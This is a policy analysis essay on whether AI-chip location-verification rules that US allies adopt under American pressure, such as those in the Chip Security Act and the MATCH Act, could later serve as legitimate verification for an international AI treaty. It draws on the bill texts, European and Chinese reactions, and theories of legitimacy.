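# Could chip security rules adopted under US pressure later serve as neutral treaty verification?

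## Chip security rules, extraterritorial controls and treaty verification

AI chips are data-centre processors that companies use by the thousand to train and run AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful ones to China, but smugglers have still taken many of them there. Members of the US Congress now want exported chips to come with a way to show whether anyone has diverted them. Any such measure, whether software, firmware, hardware or physical, is a chip security mechanism, and a law or regulation that requires one is a chip security rule. Separately, Washington is pressing allied governments to match its export controls. If allies adopted chip security rules under that pressure, the negotiators of a later AI treaty might want to use the same mechanisms to check compliance.

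Suppose an advanced chip sits in a data centre in Brazil. A US ally exported it, and the ally's law requires the chip to report its location at intervals. The ally passed that law because the United States had threatened the ally's firms with penalties. Some years later, Brazil, China, the United States and others sign a treaty that limits how many advanced chips each party may gather in one place. The location reports already exist, and using them would cost less than building a new system. Brazil would have to decide whether to accept them as evidence about its own conduct, although it had no part in writing the rule that produces them. China would have to decide whether to accept them as evidence about Brazil, or ask why no comparable reports cover chips in Virginia. Brazil and China are both third states, meaning states that are neither the United States nor an ally that adopted the rule.

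The case is invented. No such allied rule and no such treaty exists yet.

### What a chip security mechanism can show

In June 2026, Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan and a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, offered an amendment to the annual defence bill. The working definition in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) lists on-site audits or inventories at the chip's approved destination, periodic attestations by a US-headquartered company or another entity that the Commerce Secretary considers reliable, "ping-based location verification", and other methods that the secretary finds convincing. Of the methods it names, only the pings involve the chip itself, while the others rely on visits and paperwork.

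Location verification means checking where a chip is. In the ping method, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply, and the delay sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the usual example that officials could confirm a chip is not in China. The method gives only a rough location, which CNAS considers an advantage because the check reveals neither the chip's exact position nor what the owner is doing with it.

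That coarseness limits how a treaty could use the result. An agreement about how many chips sit in which country could use location reports, but an agreement that limited the training of certain AI models would need evidence about what the chips compute, which location reports don't provide. CNAS describes mechanisms that go further, such as a cap on fast communication between chips, which would stop a buyer from linking enough of them to train a leading model, and a licence that runs down as the chip works, after which the chip slows or shuts down. Huizenga's amendment does not direct the Commerce Department to require anything that hinders a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch, or any location method that needs physical changes to the hardware. A rule on this model would probably introduce the least informative mechanisms first.

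A chip that stops replying may be broken, offline or smuggled. The amendment would let the department require a report whenever a mechanism still fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be after a reasonable time for repairs. An enforcement agency can investigate such a report as a lead, but a treaty body would have to decide whether an unexplained failure to reply counts against a government.

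CNAS lists help in verifying "compliance with future international agreements" among the possible benefits of mechanisms built into hardware. But the paper matches each mechanism to American policy objectives and does not work out who would run a treaty system or see its data. CNAS also warns that commercial versions are not designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip, and any state that wanted to cheat on a treaty would be such an attacker.

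### How US law reaches a foreign factory

An extraterritorial control is an export rule that a government applies to goods foreign firms make or sell abroad. The most important American one is the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims jurisdiction over foreign-made items produced with US technology, software or tools. It began in 1959 as a narrow control on military goods. Since 2020, successive administrations have extended it to a much larger share of ordinary commerce.

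US export controls can apply to a chip that is made and sold outside the US. For example, a US company sells a chipmaking machine to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, in an allied country. The foundry uses the machine to make an advanced AI chip that a local company designed, and a buyer in China orders the chip. No American has handled the chip, and it will never enter US territory. But it counts as a foreign direct product, because the machine is essential to the production line and comes from US technology. Since it is also an advanced chip bound for China, whoever ships it needs a licence from the US Commerce Department.

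Whether US export controls apply to a foreign-made product depends on what it is, what went into making it, and where or to whom it is going. For some blacklisted buyers, the controls cover almost any type of product. Seagate, a company incorporated in Ireland, faced US enforcement for selling hard drives to Huawei. The drives were not on any list of sensitive goods, but Seagate had made them in Singapore on machines derived from controlled US technology.

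The United States keeps extending the reach of its export controls. According to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the December 2024 version covers foreign chipmaking equipment that contains any US-origin integrated circuit. That category includes circuits made on US machines, and so, on CSIS's reading, effectively every chip in the world. In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended the controls to foundries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a worldwide licence requirement for factories that transfer certain advanced chips for designers whom the US government has neither approved nor authorised.

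None of this shows where a chip is after the sale. The foreign direct product rule determines whose permission a seller needs, while a chip security rule would provide information about what happens to the chip afterwards. The United States could easily combine the two by making the security mechanism a condition of the licence.

### Who makes an AI chip

The American companies Nvidia and AMD design most of the AI chips that Washington tries to control. Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs* describes Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) as the world's biggest contract chipmaker and a key producer for Nvidia. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung are leading makers of the high-bandwidth memory that supplies data to the processor beside it. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that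 print the finest patterns, and Japanese firms make other essential equipment. CSIS cites an Accenture estimate that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more.

The United States holds a strong position in chip design but cannot control the whole supply chain alone. If it stops selling a machine to China and a Japanese or Dutch firm sells an equivalent, the control achieves little, as American officials have conceded since 2022. However, CSIS found that no ally has a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, and that allied controls mostly rest on multilateral lists of weapons-related goods. To match US controls, allied governments therefore usually have to pass new regulation, and they must either want to do so or be pushed into it.

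Allies matter less directly for chip security mechanisms than for chipmaking equipment. The designer largely determines what firmware a chip runs, so a US law could reach most AI chips through Nvidia and AMD without any allied legislation. Huizenga's amendment does not direct the department to place duties on firms that only fabricate chips. Allies can add enforcement on their own soil. The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*, which carries a Bloomberg interview with Taiwan's economy minister, reports that Taiwan does not currently treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime.

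Allies can also keep competitors from undercutting the rule. The amendment would let the Commerce Secretary waive the requirements if foreign chips without mechanisms became numerous enough to put American firms at an undue disadvantage and other powers had failed to solve the problem. A government that did not want to grant the waiver would have a reason to press allies to impose the same requirements on their own designers. This is an inference, since the amendment contains no such demand.

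### Export enforcement and treaty verification

When a state enforces its export controls, it checks compliance with its own licences, and American interest in location verification comes from this work. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Under Huizenga's amendment, the Commerce Secretary could keep a record of the location and current user of each exported chip, and could add countries to the list of forbidden destinations. The text does not direct the department to apply the requirements to chips inside the United States. These arrangements are unremarkable for export enforcement, since only the enforcing government has to believe the location data.

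Treaty verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether the parties are keeping an agreement. The parties check each other, and the evidence has to persuade governments that have reasons to doubt it, including the one it incriminates. Its credibility therefore depends heavily on the operator, which runs the system, holds its keys and data, and issues its findings. An operator with the keys that authenticate chips' replies might forge a reply, and one with the only copy of the data might discard an inconvenient record. A treaty could leave the operator's role with the US Commerce Department, share it among several states or give it to an international body. It would also have to address reciprocity, the principle that the rule makers face the same checks as everyone else. An American export rule doesn't need reciprocity because it governs chips sent to other countries.

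A third state might reject the system because it doubts that the readings are accurate, or it might accept the readings but deny that the operator has the right to judge it. The second objection concerns legitimacy, which is the belief, or the justified claim, that a rule or body has the right to be followed. Better engineering can answer doubts about accuracy, but it does much less for legitimacy, which may depend on who wrote the rule and how other governments came to accept it.

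### Between coercion and negotiation

States harmonize their rules when they bring them into line with one another. Harmonization is coerced when states do this because a stronger state would penalize refusal, and negotiated when they bargain and each can change the text or decline without a threatened penalty. Most real cases lie between these extremes.

The MATCH Act, a pending US bill on chipmaking equipment, would sit close to the coerced end. It would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American limits. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply those limits to their firms' machines. *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026), a repost on Freedom Bunker, quotes a Dutch foreign ministry spokesperson who told Politico that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners". The Wassenaar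 Arrangement, a group of exporting states that maintains shared lists of sensitive goods, is near the other end. Any member can block an addition, and the founding document bars measures directed against any state or group of states. This process can be slow, and CSIS reports that adding an item can take up to three years.

Taiwan falls in between. In February 2026 it signed a trade agreement with the United States under which, according to Global Taiwan Institute's *What's in the New US-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026), it will align its export controls with the foreign direct product rule for semiconductors and equipment. Taiwan got tariff relief in return. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* links the planned criminal penalties to a deal that cut US tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15%. The economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin,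 told Bloomberg that the coming controls followed from Taiwan's commitments in the agreement, while Chuang's *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (2026) presents them as a proactive step to keep Taiwan from becoming a loophole. Both accounts may be right. The tariff relief is harder to classify, because the United States had imposed the tariff itself, so lifting it can look like either a reward or the end of a threat.

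Exemptions work in a similar way. Under the November 2026 rule, chip designers headquartered in Taiwan or in certain favoured country groups can qualify as authorised. Israeli designers cannot, and must already hold a separate approval to avoid disruption. CNAS recommended in 2024 that Washington exempt chips with suitable security features from new restrictions. A buyer that accepted a location check in return for such an exemption would be making a real choice, but among options written by another government. Placing such a case on the scale requires knowing the consequences of refusal and whether the buyer's government could change the text.

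### Three audiences whose trust may differ

The rival that a treaty would restrict, most obviously China, has the strongest reasons for suspicion, because it would see a system that its competitor designed to keep chips away from it. Accurate findings might not satisfy Beijing, which would also want to know who could manipulate them and whether they covered American data centres. Mechanisms attached to American exports would also provide no information about chips that China made itself. China could also respond with measures of its own. CSIS counts at least five Chinese laws since 2020 that strengthen the country's economic security powers, and notes that recent changes let Beijing apply export controls outside its borders and to particular countries.

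Non-aligned buyers are in a different position. The United States may not regard Brazil or Malaysia as an adversary, but the November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to both, and to Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for some US-related or preapproved parties. These governments want the chips, so they may tolerate location checks as a condition of supply and still object if someone proposes using the data as evidence against them. Their acceptance of the checks as buyers would therefore be weak evidence that they would trust a treaty system. Huizenga's amendment would address one of their likely concerns by requiring the department to clarify how the rules apply in countries with data localization or privacy laws, but the department would make that decision itself.

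An ally that adopted the rule may trust the technology well enough, having helped to run it, but it might not keep running it. A government that passed a law to avoid a penalty might enforce it loosely or repeal it once the threat receded, leaving a gap in any treaty that relied on its records. If the ally came to value the system, however, it could vouch for it to states that would not trust US assurances. The ally and the buyer could therefore accept the rule while the rival rejected it, and the rule would then be of little use in a treaty meant mainly to check the rival.

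### What has happened so far

No ally appears to have adopted a chip security rule under threat of a US penalty. The MATCH Act contains a threat with a deadline, but it concerns chipmaking equipment. The proposed location requirement is in a different bill, the Chip Security Act. In November, the Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the defence bill contained both. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers were still circulating revised language at the end of the month.

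American pressure has nonetheless extended beyond equipment. Under a trade deal with Washington, Taiwan plans to add AI servers and cutting-edge chips to its list of controlled items. This is the closest an ally has come so far to adopting chip security rules under US pressure, but the reported plans cover licences and criminal penalties and lack the essential feature, a requirement to verify where chips are. Nvidia has meanwhile said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips. That may spread location checks faster than any statute, but it is a company's condition of sale, not a rule adopted by an allied government.

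The question therefore arises only if allies adopt such rules under pressure and states later agree a treaty that could use them. No study has tested it directly. The available evidence comes from the texts of the bills and governments' reactions to them, theories of legitimacy, experiments on imposed and agreed rules, older verification systems, and technical work on whether a distrustful state could check a chip for itself.

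## What the US bills demand and how other governments have responded

For several years before the MATCH Act, American officials pressed allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China. No statute set the terms, so officials could tighten a licence rule, offer an exemption or drop a demand as talks went on. The bills now in Congress would write many of those choices into law.

### Pressure on the Netherlands and Japan before 2026

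During Donald Trump's first term, ASML was due to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to a Chinese customer. The machine contained too little American content for US law to apply. According to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter opposing the bill, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the matter with Mark Rutte, then the Dutch prime minister, and the Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment. The export licence lapsed and the machine was never shipped.

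The Netherlands has barred ASML from selling its latest generation of chipmaking machines to China since 2019, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. In 2023 it extended the curbs to the best machines of the previous generation, which print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Japan introduced its own controls on chipmaking equipment that year.

The United States then required an American licence for two more ASML models. The Dutch government extended its own controls to them, and in September 2024 ASML told shareholders that the Dutch government would take over the licensing from the United States. The Dutch had regained authority over these exports by adopting a restriction the United States already applied. When the Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule to foreign chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it offered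 other countries a similar arrangement by exempting those with matching controls, including Japan and the Netherlands.

These episodes are hard to place between coercion and negotiation. The Dutch wrote their own regulations, kept their own licensing office, and adopted narrower controls than the Americans did. But they knew that ASML relied on American components and that Washington was willing to extend its law to them. The public record doesn't show how much weight Dutch ministers gave to the intelligence and how much to the possible penalty.

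The sponsors of the MATCH Act complain about the narrower allied controls. Amuse on X cites an investigation led by John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The investigation found that sales by five leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers to state-owned Chinese firms rose from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024.

### The MATCH Act in its House and Senate versions

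Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, announced the MATCH Act on 2 April 2026. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) describes the deadline for allies under the heading "Leverage for Diplomatic Negotiations". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a supporter quoted in the announcement, calls it a simple rule under which allies match American controls or the United States closes the loopholes itself. The sponsors therefore present the penalty for refusal as part of the bill's design, more openly than in any of the earlier episodes.

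Both chambers first gave allies a deadline of 150 days, which Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* also reports for the original House bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee then extended the deadline to 240 days in Baumgartner's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The Senate kept 150 days in the version for its defence bill, but *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports a longer possible extension.

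| Version | Time for allies to match | Extension | When US controls on foreign tools follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate sponsors' announcement, April 2026 (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts) | 150 days | A national security waiver, length not stated | Allies cannot demonstrate progress |
| House committee text, April 2026 (Baumgartner) | 240 days | One, of up to 60 days | Agencies cannot certify that every allied supplier country has matched |
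| Senate defence-bill version (Zhang) | 150 days | One, of up to 90 days | Diplomacy is exhausted and further delay would materially undermine US security |

An ally would have at most 300 days under the House text and 240 under the Senate one. The difference in the final column probably matters more. Under the House text, US controls apply automatically to any supplier country that has not adopted matching controls. The Senate version requires officials to make further findings first, so an administration that wanted to avoid a confrontation could withhold them.

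Under the House text, an ally's parliament could write its own rules, but US agencies would decide whether they had "the same practical effect" as the American ones. If they did, the agencies could lift the American controls on the ally's exports, but would have to explain to Congress how they planned to keep monitoring the ally. They would also have to reimpose the controls within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its own, even if only through how it handled licences.

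The Commerce Department would also write directly to the chief executives of allied toolmakers to describe their obligations and the penalties for breaking them. Under the House text, covered items include foreign-made goods with any controlled American content, and foreign goods containing chips that were presumably designed or produced with technology under US jurisdiction.

In June 2026 Michael Baumgartner, the Republican who leads the House bill, offered a revised version as an amendment to the defence bill. The amendment would require the agencies to consult partners and allies when identifying the equipment that needs controls, which would give allies some say over scope. But it would also let the agencies send Congress their certifications and several reports in confidence, so a third state that wanted to know whether an ally's controls worked might never see the American assessment.

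Both House texts expire after five years. An ally that adopted controls only to avoid the penalty could then lose its main reason to keep them, and an arms control treaty would normally need to last longer than five years.

The MATCH Act covers only chipmaking equipment, but Congress could use the same model for a chip security mandate. American agencies would then certify that an ally's location checks had the same practical effect as American ones, and would monitor whether the ally later weakened them. A third state would have reason to see the ally's records as part of an American system, even if the ally's own law required them.

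### The Chip Security Act clause by clause

Suppose a Malaysian company and the local subsidiary of an American cloud provider run neighbouring data centres in Malaysia with the same American-designed chips. Under Huizenga's amendment, the House version from June 2026, the subsidiary could satisfy the Commerce Department by periodically attesting that it can account for all its chips. It would also have to certify that it keeps continuous and secure control over their operation, repair and disposal. The Malaysian company could do this only if the Commerce Secretary judged it reliable. Otherwise it might have to accept inspections or location pings. The rule would treat the two companies differently because one has an American parent, even though both operate under Malaysian law.

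A separate clause lets the secretary require mechanisms that vary "by geographical region and by party", taking account of national security interests, foreign policy objectives and the risk of diversion. This makes sense for export enforcement, because chips are more likely to be diverted in some places than in others. It would be awkward for a treaty body, which would have to compare reports from different mechanisms. A government subject to a stricter mechanism could also argue that the United States had chosen it for foreign policy reasons.

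The duty covers exports, re-exports to another country and transfers within a foreign country, but not chips in the United States. If the Malaysian company sold its servers to a buyer in the next town, the sale could still fall under the American requirement. The Malaysian government could then see an American agency following a domestic sale in Malaysia, while a sale between two companies in Virginia faced no such check. The requirement applies only to products designed or marketed for data centres, and excludes ordinary central processors and most network switches.

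Foreign governments have no assigned part in writing the rule, though they could presumably comment during the public consultation. The Commerce Department would consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and take input from industry, technical experts, academics and federal research centres. It would report to Congress within 210 days and issue a final rule within a year. The report would be unclassified, perhaps with a classified annex, so other governments could read most of the reasoning behind the choice of mechanisms.

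Under the amendment, the secretary could verify the ownership and location of an exported chip "in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate". To keep a record of locations and users, the department could demand information from anyone involved in a chip's design, sale, distribution or physical security. The amendment contains no procedure for another government to inspect the record or dispute an entry. It also applies a section of the 2018 export control law that largely exempts such decisions from the ordinary process for court review of agency action. If the record wrongly showed that chips had left a Brazilian data centre, Brazil would have to raise the error with the same department that keeps the record.

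The requirements could also grow. After two years, and then annually for three more, the department would assess whether to strengthen the mechanisms, including ways to stop tampering and prevent "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of the chips. That language extends beyond a chip's location towards its use. The secretary could then make stronger mechanisms compulsory for later exports. A state that accepted location checks under a treaty would want to know whether the United States could later alter the mechanism without asking the other parties.

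Other clauses would reassure buyers. The clause on kill switches also covers geofences, which disable a chip outside a permitted area, and anything else that meaningfully undermines a chip's cybersecurity. When considering stronger mechanisms, the department would have to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks and check whether each method would introduce new vulnerabilities. It would also have to allow flexibility where data localization or privacy laws called for it. The department's report could also recommend looser export limits for chips with security mechanisms.

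The act's protection against kill switches is weaker than it looks. Under one clause, the act does not direct the secretary to require a kill switch, but the clause does not forbid the secretary from requiring one, and another clause preserves all the secretary's other enforcement powers. Foreign governments' lawyers would probably notice this. Congress could remove much of the doubt by forbidding kill switches, although foreign governments would still have to believe that the chips contained none.

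### Where the bills stood in early December 2026

The clauses above come from one House text. The defence bill that Congress passes could contain a different version or neither act, and in the autumn the two chambers were still some way from agreeing on a text. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the bill that the full House had passed with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. By November, the Senate's bill included both acts and the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more oversight of advanced chip exports.

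Support grew in November as Congress examined possible security breaches at Nvidia involving China. On 12 November three Republican House committee chairmen called for adding the MATCH Act and three other export control bills to the defence bill. The Korea Times reported that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader and probable next Speaker, would work to keep the Senate provisions in the final text.

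The administration was less committed. Its officials gave technical feedback on the MATCH Act but did not endorse it. Amuse on X reports that the White House asked congressional staff to limit the bill to equipment for advanced chips. The White House also added provisions to the AI Overwatch Act aimed at Chinese companies that use American chips through data centres abroad. These provisions would bring more foreign data centres under American scrutiny.

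On 16 October the National Association of Manufacturers, the National Foreign Trade Council and SEMI, the trade association for chip equipment makers, urged Senate leaders to reconsider the export control amendments in the package. They warned that rigid restrictions would harm cooperation with allies.

The latest development came on 3 December, when Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first publicly supported including chip measures in the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which relays a Politico report. The Senate had referred the original bill, Ricketts, Kim and colleagues' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), to his committee in April. Congress had not yet settled the final defence bill.

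The debate in Washington has largely overlooked how the outcome affects the treaty question. If Congress adopted the Chip Security Act alone, only American law would require the location data, and a third state would be judging an openly American system. Allied governments would become involved only if Washington later asked them to copy the requirement, and the MATCH Act would give it a tested way to ask.

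### European objections

The Dutch government lobbied against the MATCH Act in June 2026, arguing that the Netherlands must decide its own export controls. In September, Prime Minister Rob Jetten was confident of reaching a compromise with Washington, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten* (2026).

The Dutch position hardened in the last week of November, as the bill's chances improved. On 25 November Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen told reporters in Beijing that his government was focused on stopping the act from passing. The next day Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that the Netherlands would "not be told what to do" by the United States, according to Arab News' *Dutch PM to discuss MATCH Act chipmaking export controls with Trump*. He added that Europe was considering countermeasures. On 27 November Jetten called the proposal disproportionate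 and unacceptable, according to ANP's *Jetten wil ASML bespreken met Trump op G20 in Miami*. He said he would raise it with Trump at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December. His cabinet also wanted Congress to detach the act from the defence bill, because it saw almost no chance that Congress would reject the defence bill.

Other European governments joined in on 30 November, when EU trade ministers met and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, took part by video. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed", according to an AFP dispatch in The Straits Times, *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), Chinese state agency Xinhua's summary of a Politico article, lists Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden as backing the Dutch. Germany has an industrial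 stake because two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. France's trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said the EU would "have a response" if the act affected European companies.

Šefčovič's remark comes close to distinguishing coerced from negotiated harmonization. He offered to deepen coordination with the United States through dialogue "on an equal footing" and did not object to controls as such. The Netherlands had accepted earlier American requests, which makes it more plausible that the Dutch care about how controls are adopted and are not simply using this as a pretext.

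The European objections also concern the substance of the controls. The MATCH Act would cover most of the DUV machines that ASML can still sell to China. ASML expects China to account for about 20% of its net sales in 2026, down from 29.1% in 2025. Jetten and ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, both argue that new restrictions would speed up China's development of its own machines. Šefčovič also disputes the sponsors' premise, saying that Europe's existing controls work and nothing is leaking through them. A government with this much revenue at risk would probably oppose the same controls even if Washington proposed them without pressure, so these statements don't show how much the method of adoption matters by itself.

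The Dutch are also preparing for the possibility that the act passes. Sjoerdsma said on 30 November that the Americans were willing to keep talking and that implementing the law was "a choice that the administration can make". Amuse on X reports that he intends to ask the administration not to enforce it. An ally that hopes for weak enforcement of an American law might enforce its own just as weakly, a risk that the House text's clause on licensing practices is meant to address.

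All these objections concern equipment controls, not location checks on chips, which would cost ASML nothing directly. European governments could oppose the MATCH Act and still accept chip security rules, particularly if they thought smuggling was a real problem. They could also object to a foreign agency keeping a record of the chips in European data centres, because of privacy and sovereignty concerns that don't arise in the equipment dispute.

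### Beijing's statements and the Nvidia H20 summons

China has denounced the MATCH Act as "technological terrorism" and has repeatedly described the three bills in the defence package as attempts to weaponize trade and technology. These statements express hostility to the American controls as a whole but give little indication of how China regards location verification, because a government that wants the chips and machines would oppose the bills even if they contained no tracking requirement.

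On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to stay within US export limits. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features on exported chips, and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia's location-tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were already mature. It asked the company to explain the risk of backdoors, meaning hidden means of access, and to submit supporting documents.

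Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor for remote access or control. A few days later, its chief security officer published a post rejecting kill switches in principle, arguing that attackers could exploit a built-in means of control.

The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor, and no American law required one. The Chip Security Act was still a bill, introduced in Congress two months earlier, but the proposal to track chips was enough for a Chinese agency to question chips already on sale. If the act passed, Chinese officials could cite a statute when making the same accusation, and Nvidia would find it harder to deny that its exported products served American enforcement. Nvidia's own location requirement for some overseas cloud providers may already have made that harder to deny.

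Beijing had other reasons for the summons. Washington had only recently allowed H20 sales to resume, and Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. A security warning would have encouraged them to do so whether or not the regulator believed it. The two governments were also bargaining over trade at the time.

Even if the suspicion was sincere, it concerned a mechanism that China could not inspect and that a rival's legislators had proposed. China might view a mechanism differently if its own engineers had examined it, if China shared the keys, and if it also applied to chips in the United States. China might equally refuse any foreign component that could report on its data centres, and the summons is consistent with either response.

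### How much weight official statements can bear

The Dutch position moved from confidence in a compromise to "unacceptable" in about two months, with no reported change in Dutch views on chip technology. The bill had become more likely to pass and the Dutch government had a meeting with Trump coming up, so the prime minister had good reason to state his objections as strongly as he could. Berendsen spoke in Beijing, where the Chinese government could also hear that the Netherlands was resisting. Such statements are evidence of what a government wants others to believe during a negotiation, and it may later settle for something quite different.

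The earlier Dutch record supports this reading. The Netherlands accepted restrictions in 2019, 2023 and 2024, each time after American pressure, and its ministers now defend the resulting controls as effective national policy. The current Dutch objection to the MATCH Act might fade in the same way if Congress passed the act and the Dutch government obtained some concession. It might also last, because a statutory deadline is more humiliating than a private request. The statements made so far do not show which will happen.

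The governments with the most to say about the MATCH Act are those whose companies make chip equipment, and China, which buys it. Brazil, India, Malaysia and the Gulf states would encounter US policy mainly as chip buyers, so European statements about ASML are a poor guide to their views. South Korea's position is different again, because it is a major producer of memory chips and a US ally that Washington could ask to adopt its rules. Under the Chip Security Act, these governments could write location checks into their own licensing rules, restrict the transfer of the location data abroad, or demand access to the Commerce Department's record as a condition of cooperation. Each step has drawbacks for the government taking it, so it would be better evidence than a press statement of the terms on which that government might trust the system.

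## Theory: does the way a rule was adopted affect its later legitimacy?

Governments' statements about the chip bills are weak evidence of how they would treat a chip security rule that had been in force for ten years. Scholars have long argued about older rules that were also adopted under pressure. Some think a state has little obligation to follow a rule it never freely accepted. Others point out that powerful states wrote many of the common standards that weaker states now use and want to keep.

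### Consent

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, ask when an international body such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) has the right to rule. They separate this from whether people believe it has that right. A body with the right to rule gives states a reason to comply that doesn't depend on what they think of each decision. Under an AI treaty, a state such as Brazil would then take a finding seriously because the proper body had issued it, without insisting on redoing the whole analysis first.

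An older view holds that state consent makes international bodies legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane reject it, partly because many governments abuse their own citizens and so have no legitimacy to pass on. They also doubt that weak states consent freely. They call a weak democracy's participation in the WTO "hardly voluntary" because it would suffer so much by staying out. They still presume that an international body is illegitimate unless democratic states continue to consent to it. They also require the body to respect basic human rights, deliver benefits that states could not otherwise get, and live up to its own stated procedures and goals.

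An ally that adopted a chip security rule to spare its companies a penalty would have given the kind of consent that Buchanan and Keohane discount. But Brazil, whose trust is in doubt, was never party to that bargain. It would consent only by signing the AI treaty, and if it signed freely, that could make up for much of the legitimacy the rule had lacked. If refusing the treaty meant losing access to advanced chips, however, Brazil's signature would be no more voluntary than the ally's law.

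Serious consequences for refusing a rule can't by themselves make it illegitimate. If they did, much of world trade law would rest on defective consent, yet states with little bargaining power have brought cases under it for decades. Buchanan and Keohane care more about whether consent continues and whether outsiders can challenge the institution. They describe the World Bank as highly accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors. The Commerce Department would be similar under Huizenga's amendment, because it would answer to Congress while Malaysia could only write letters. A treaty that gave Malaysia a vote on the operator's mandate would meet this objection however the ally had come to adopt the rules.

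This standard is less useful in China's case. It gives weight to the consent of democracies that respect rights, so China's refusal would count for little morally, but a treaty that needed China's participation would still fail.

Hurd (1999), in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, treats legitimacy purely as an actor's belief that it ought to obey a rule. He contrasts this with two other reasons for obeying, fear of punishment and self-interest. An enforcer that relies on fear has to spend heavily on surveillance, compliance drops when nobody is watching, and resentment makes unforced compliance less likely in future. The House version of the MATCH Act, with its continued monitoring of allies, fits this description. If Hurd is right, reluctant allies would keep their least detailed location records wherever Washington had stopped checking.

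However, Hurd thinks that most social structures begin in coercion or self-interest and may later acquire their own legitimacy. He suggests that perhaps all modern liberal democracies began that way. A rule gains legitimacy when people absorb it into their sense of what is proper and stop recalculating whether to follow it. Customs officers, for example, might come to regard an untracked chip shipment as suspicious in itself, much as they now regard a shipment without papers.

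Outsiders would have trouble telling whether this had happened. Hurd points out that compliance alone doesn't show motive, because governments comply in the same way whether they act from fear, self-interest or conviction. How they behave after the threat ends would be better evidence. If a chip security mandate for allies expired after five years, as it would under the House texts of the MATCH Act, and allied parliaments then renewed their own laws, fear would be a poor explanation for the renewals, though self-interest would still be a possible one.

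### Control of the hub

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, worry less about how a system began than about who can exploit it. They observe that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because banks and internet companies find it cheaper to centralise and newcomers connect to whichever hub already has the most users. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, and can cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

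To watch or exclude others through a network, a state needs a hub on the right territory and domestic institutions that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman argue that in financial messaging, the United States and its allies could do both as long as they agreed with one another. With internet communications, the United States could collect information without its allies' consent, but its domestic institutions did not let it demand that other states be cut off.

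Chip design has a similar structure. Nvidia and AMD are the hubs, American export law already supplies the chokepoint, and a record of where every exported chip is would add the panopticon. Banks, however, built their messaging network to move money, and governments only later used it for surveillance. Congress would require location checks so that American officials could see where chips went, and Brazil would know that from the start.

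The argument is a strong reason to distrust an American operator, but it doesn't depend on how allies came to adopt the rule. If all the parties freely negotiated a verification system but sent the chips' replies through an American company's servers, American officials might still be able to order the company to hand over the data. If an ally instead adopted its rule under threat, but kept the records at home and shared the keys with several other states, Washington would have less to exploit.

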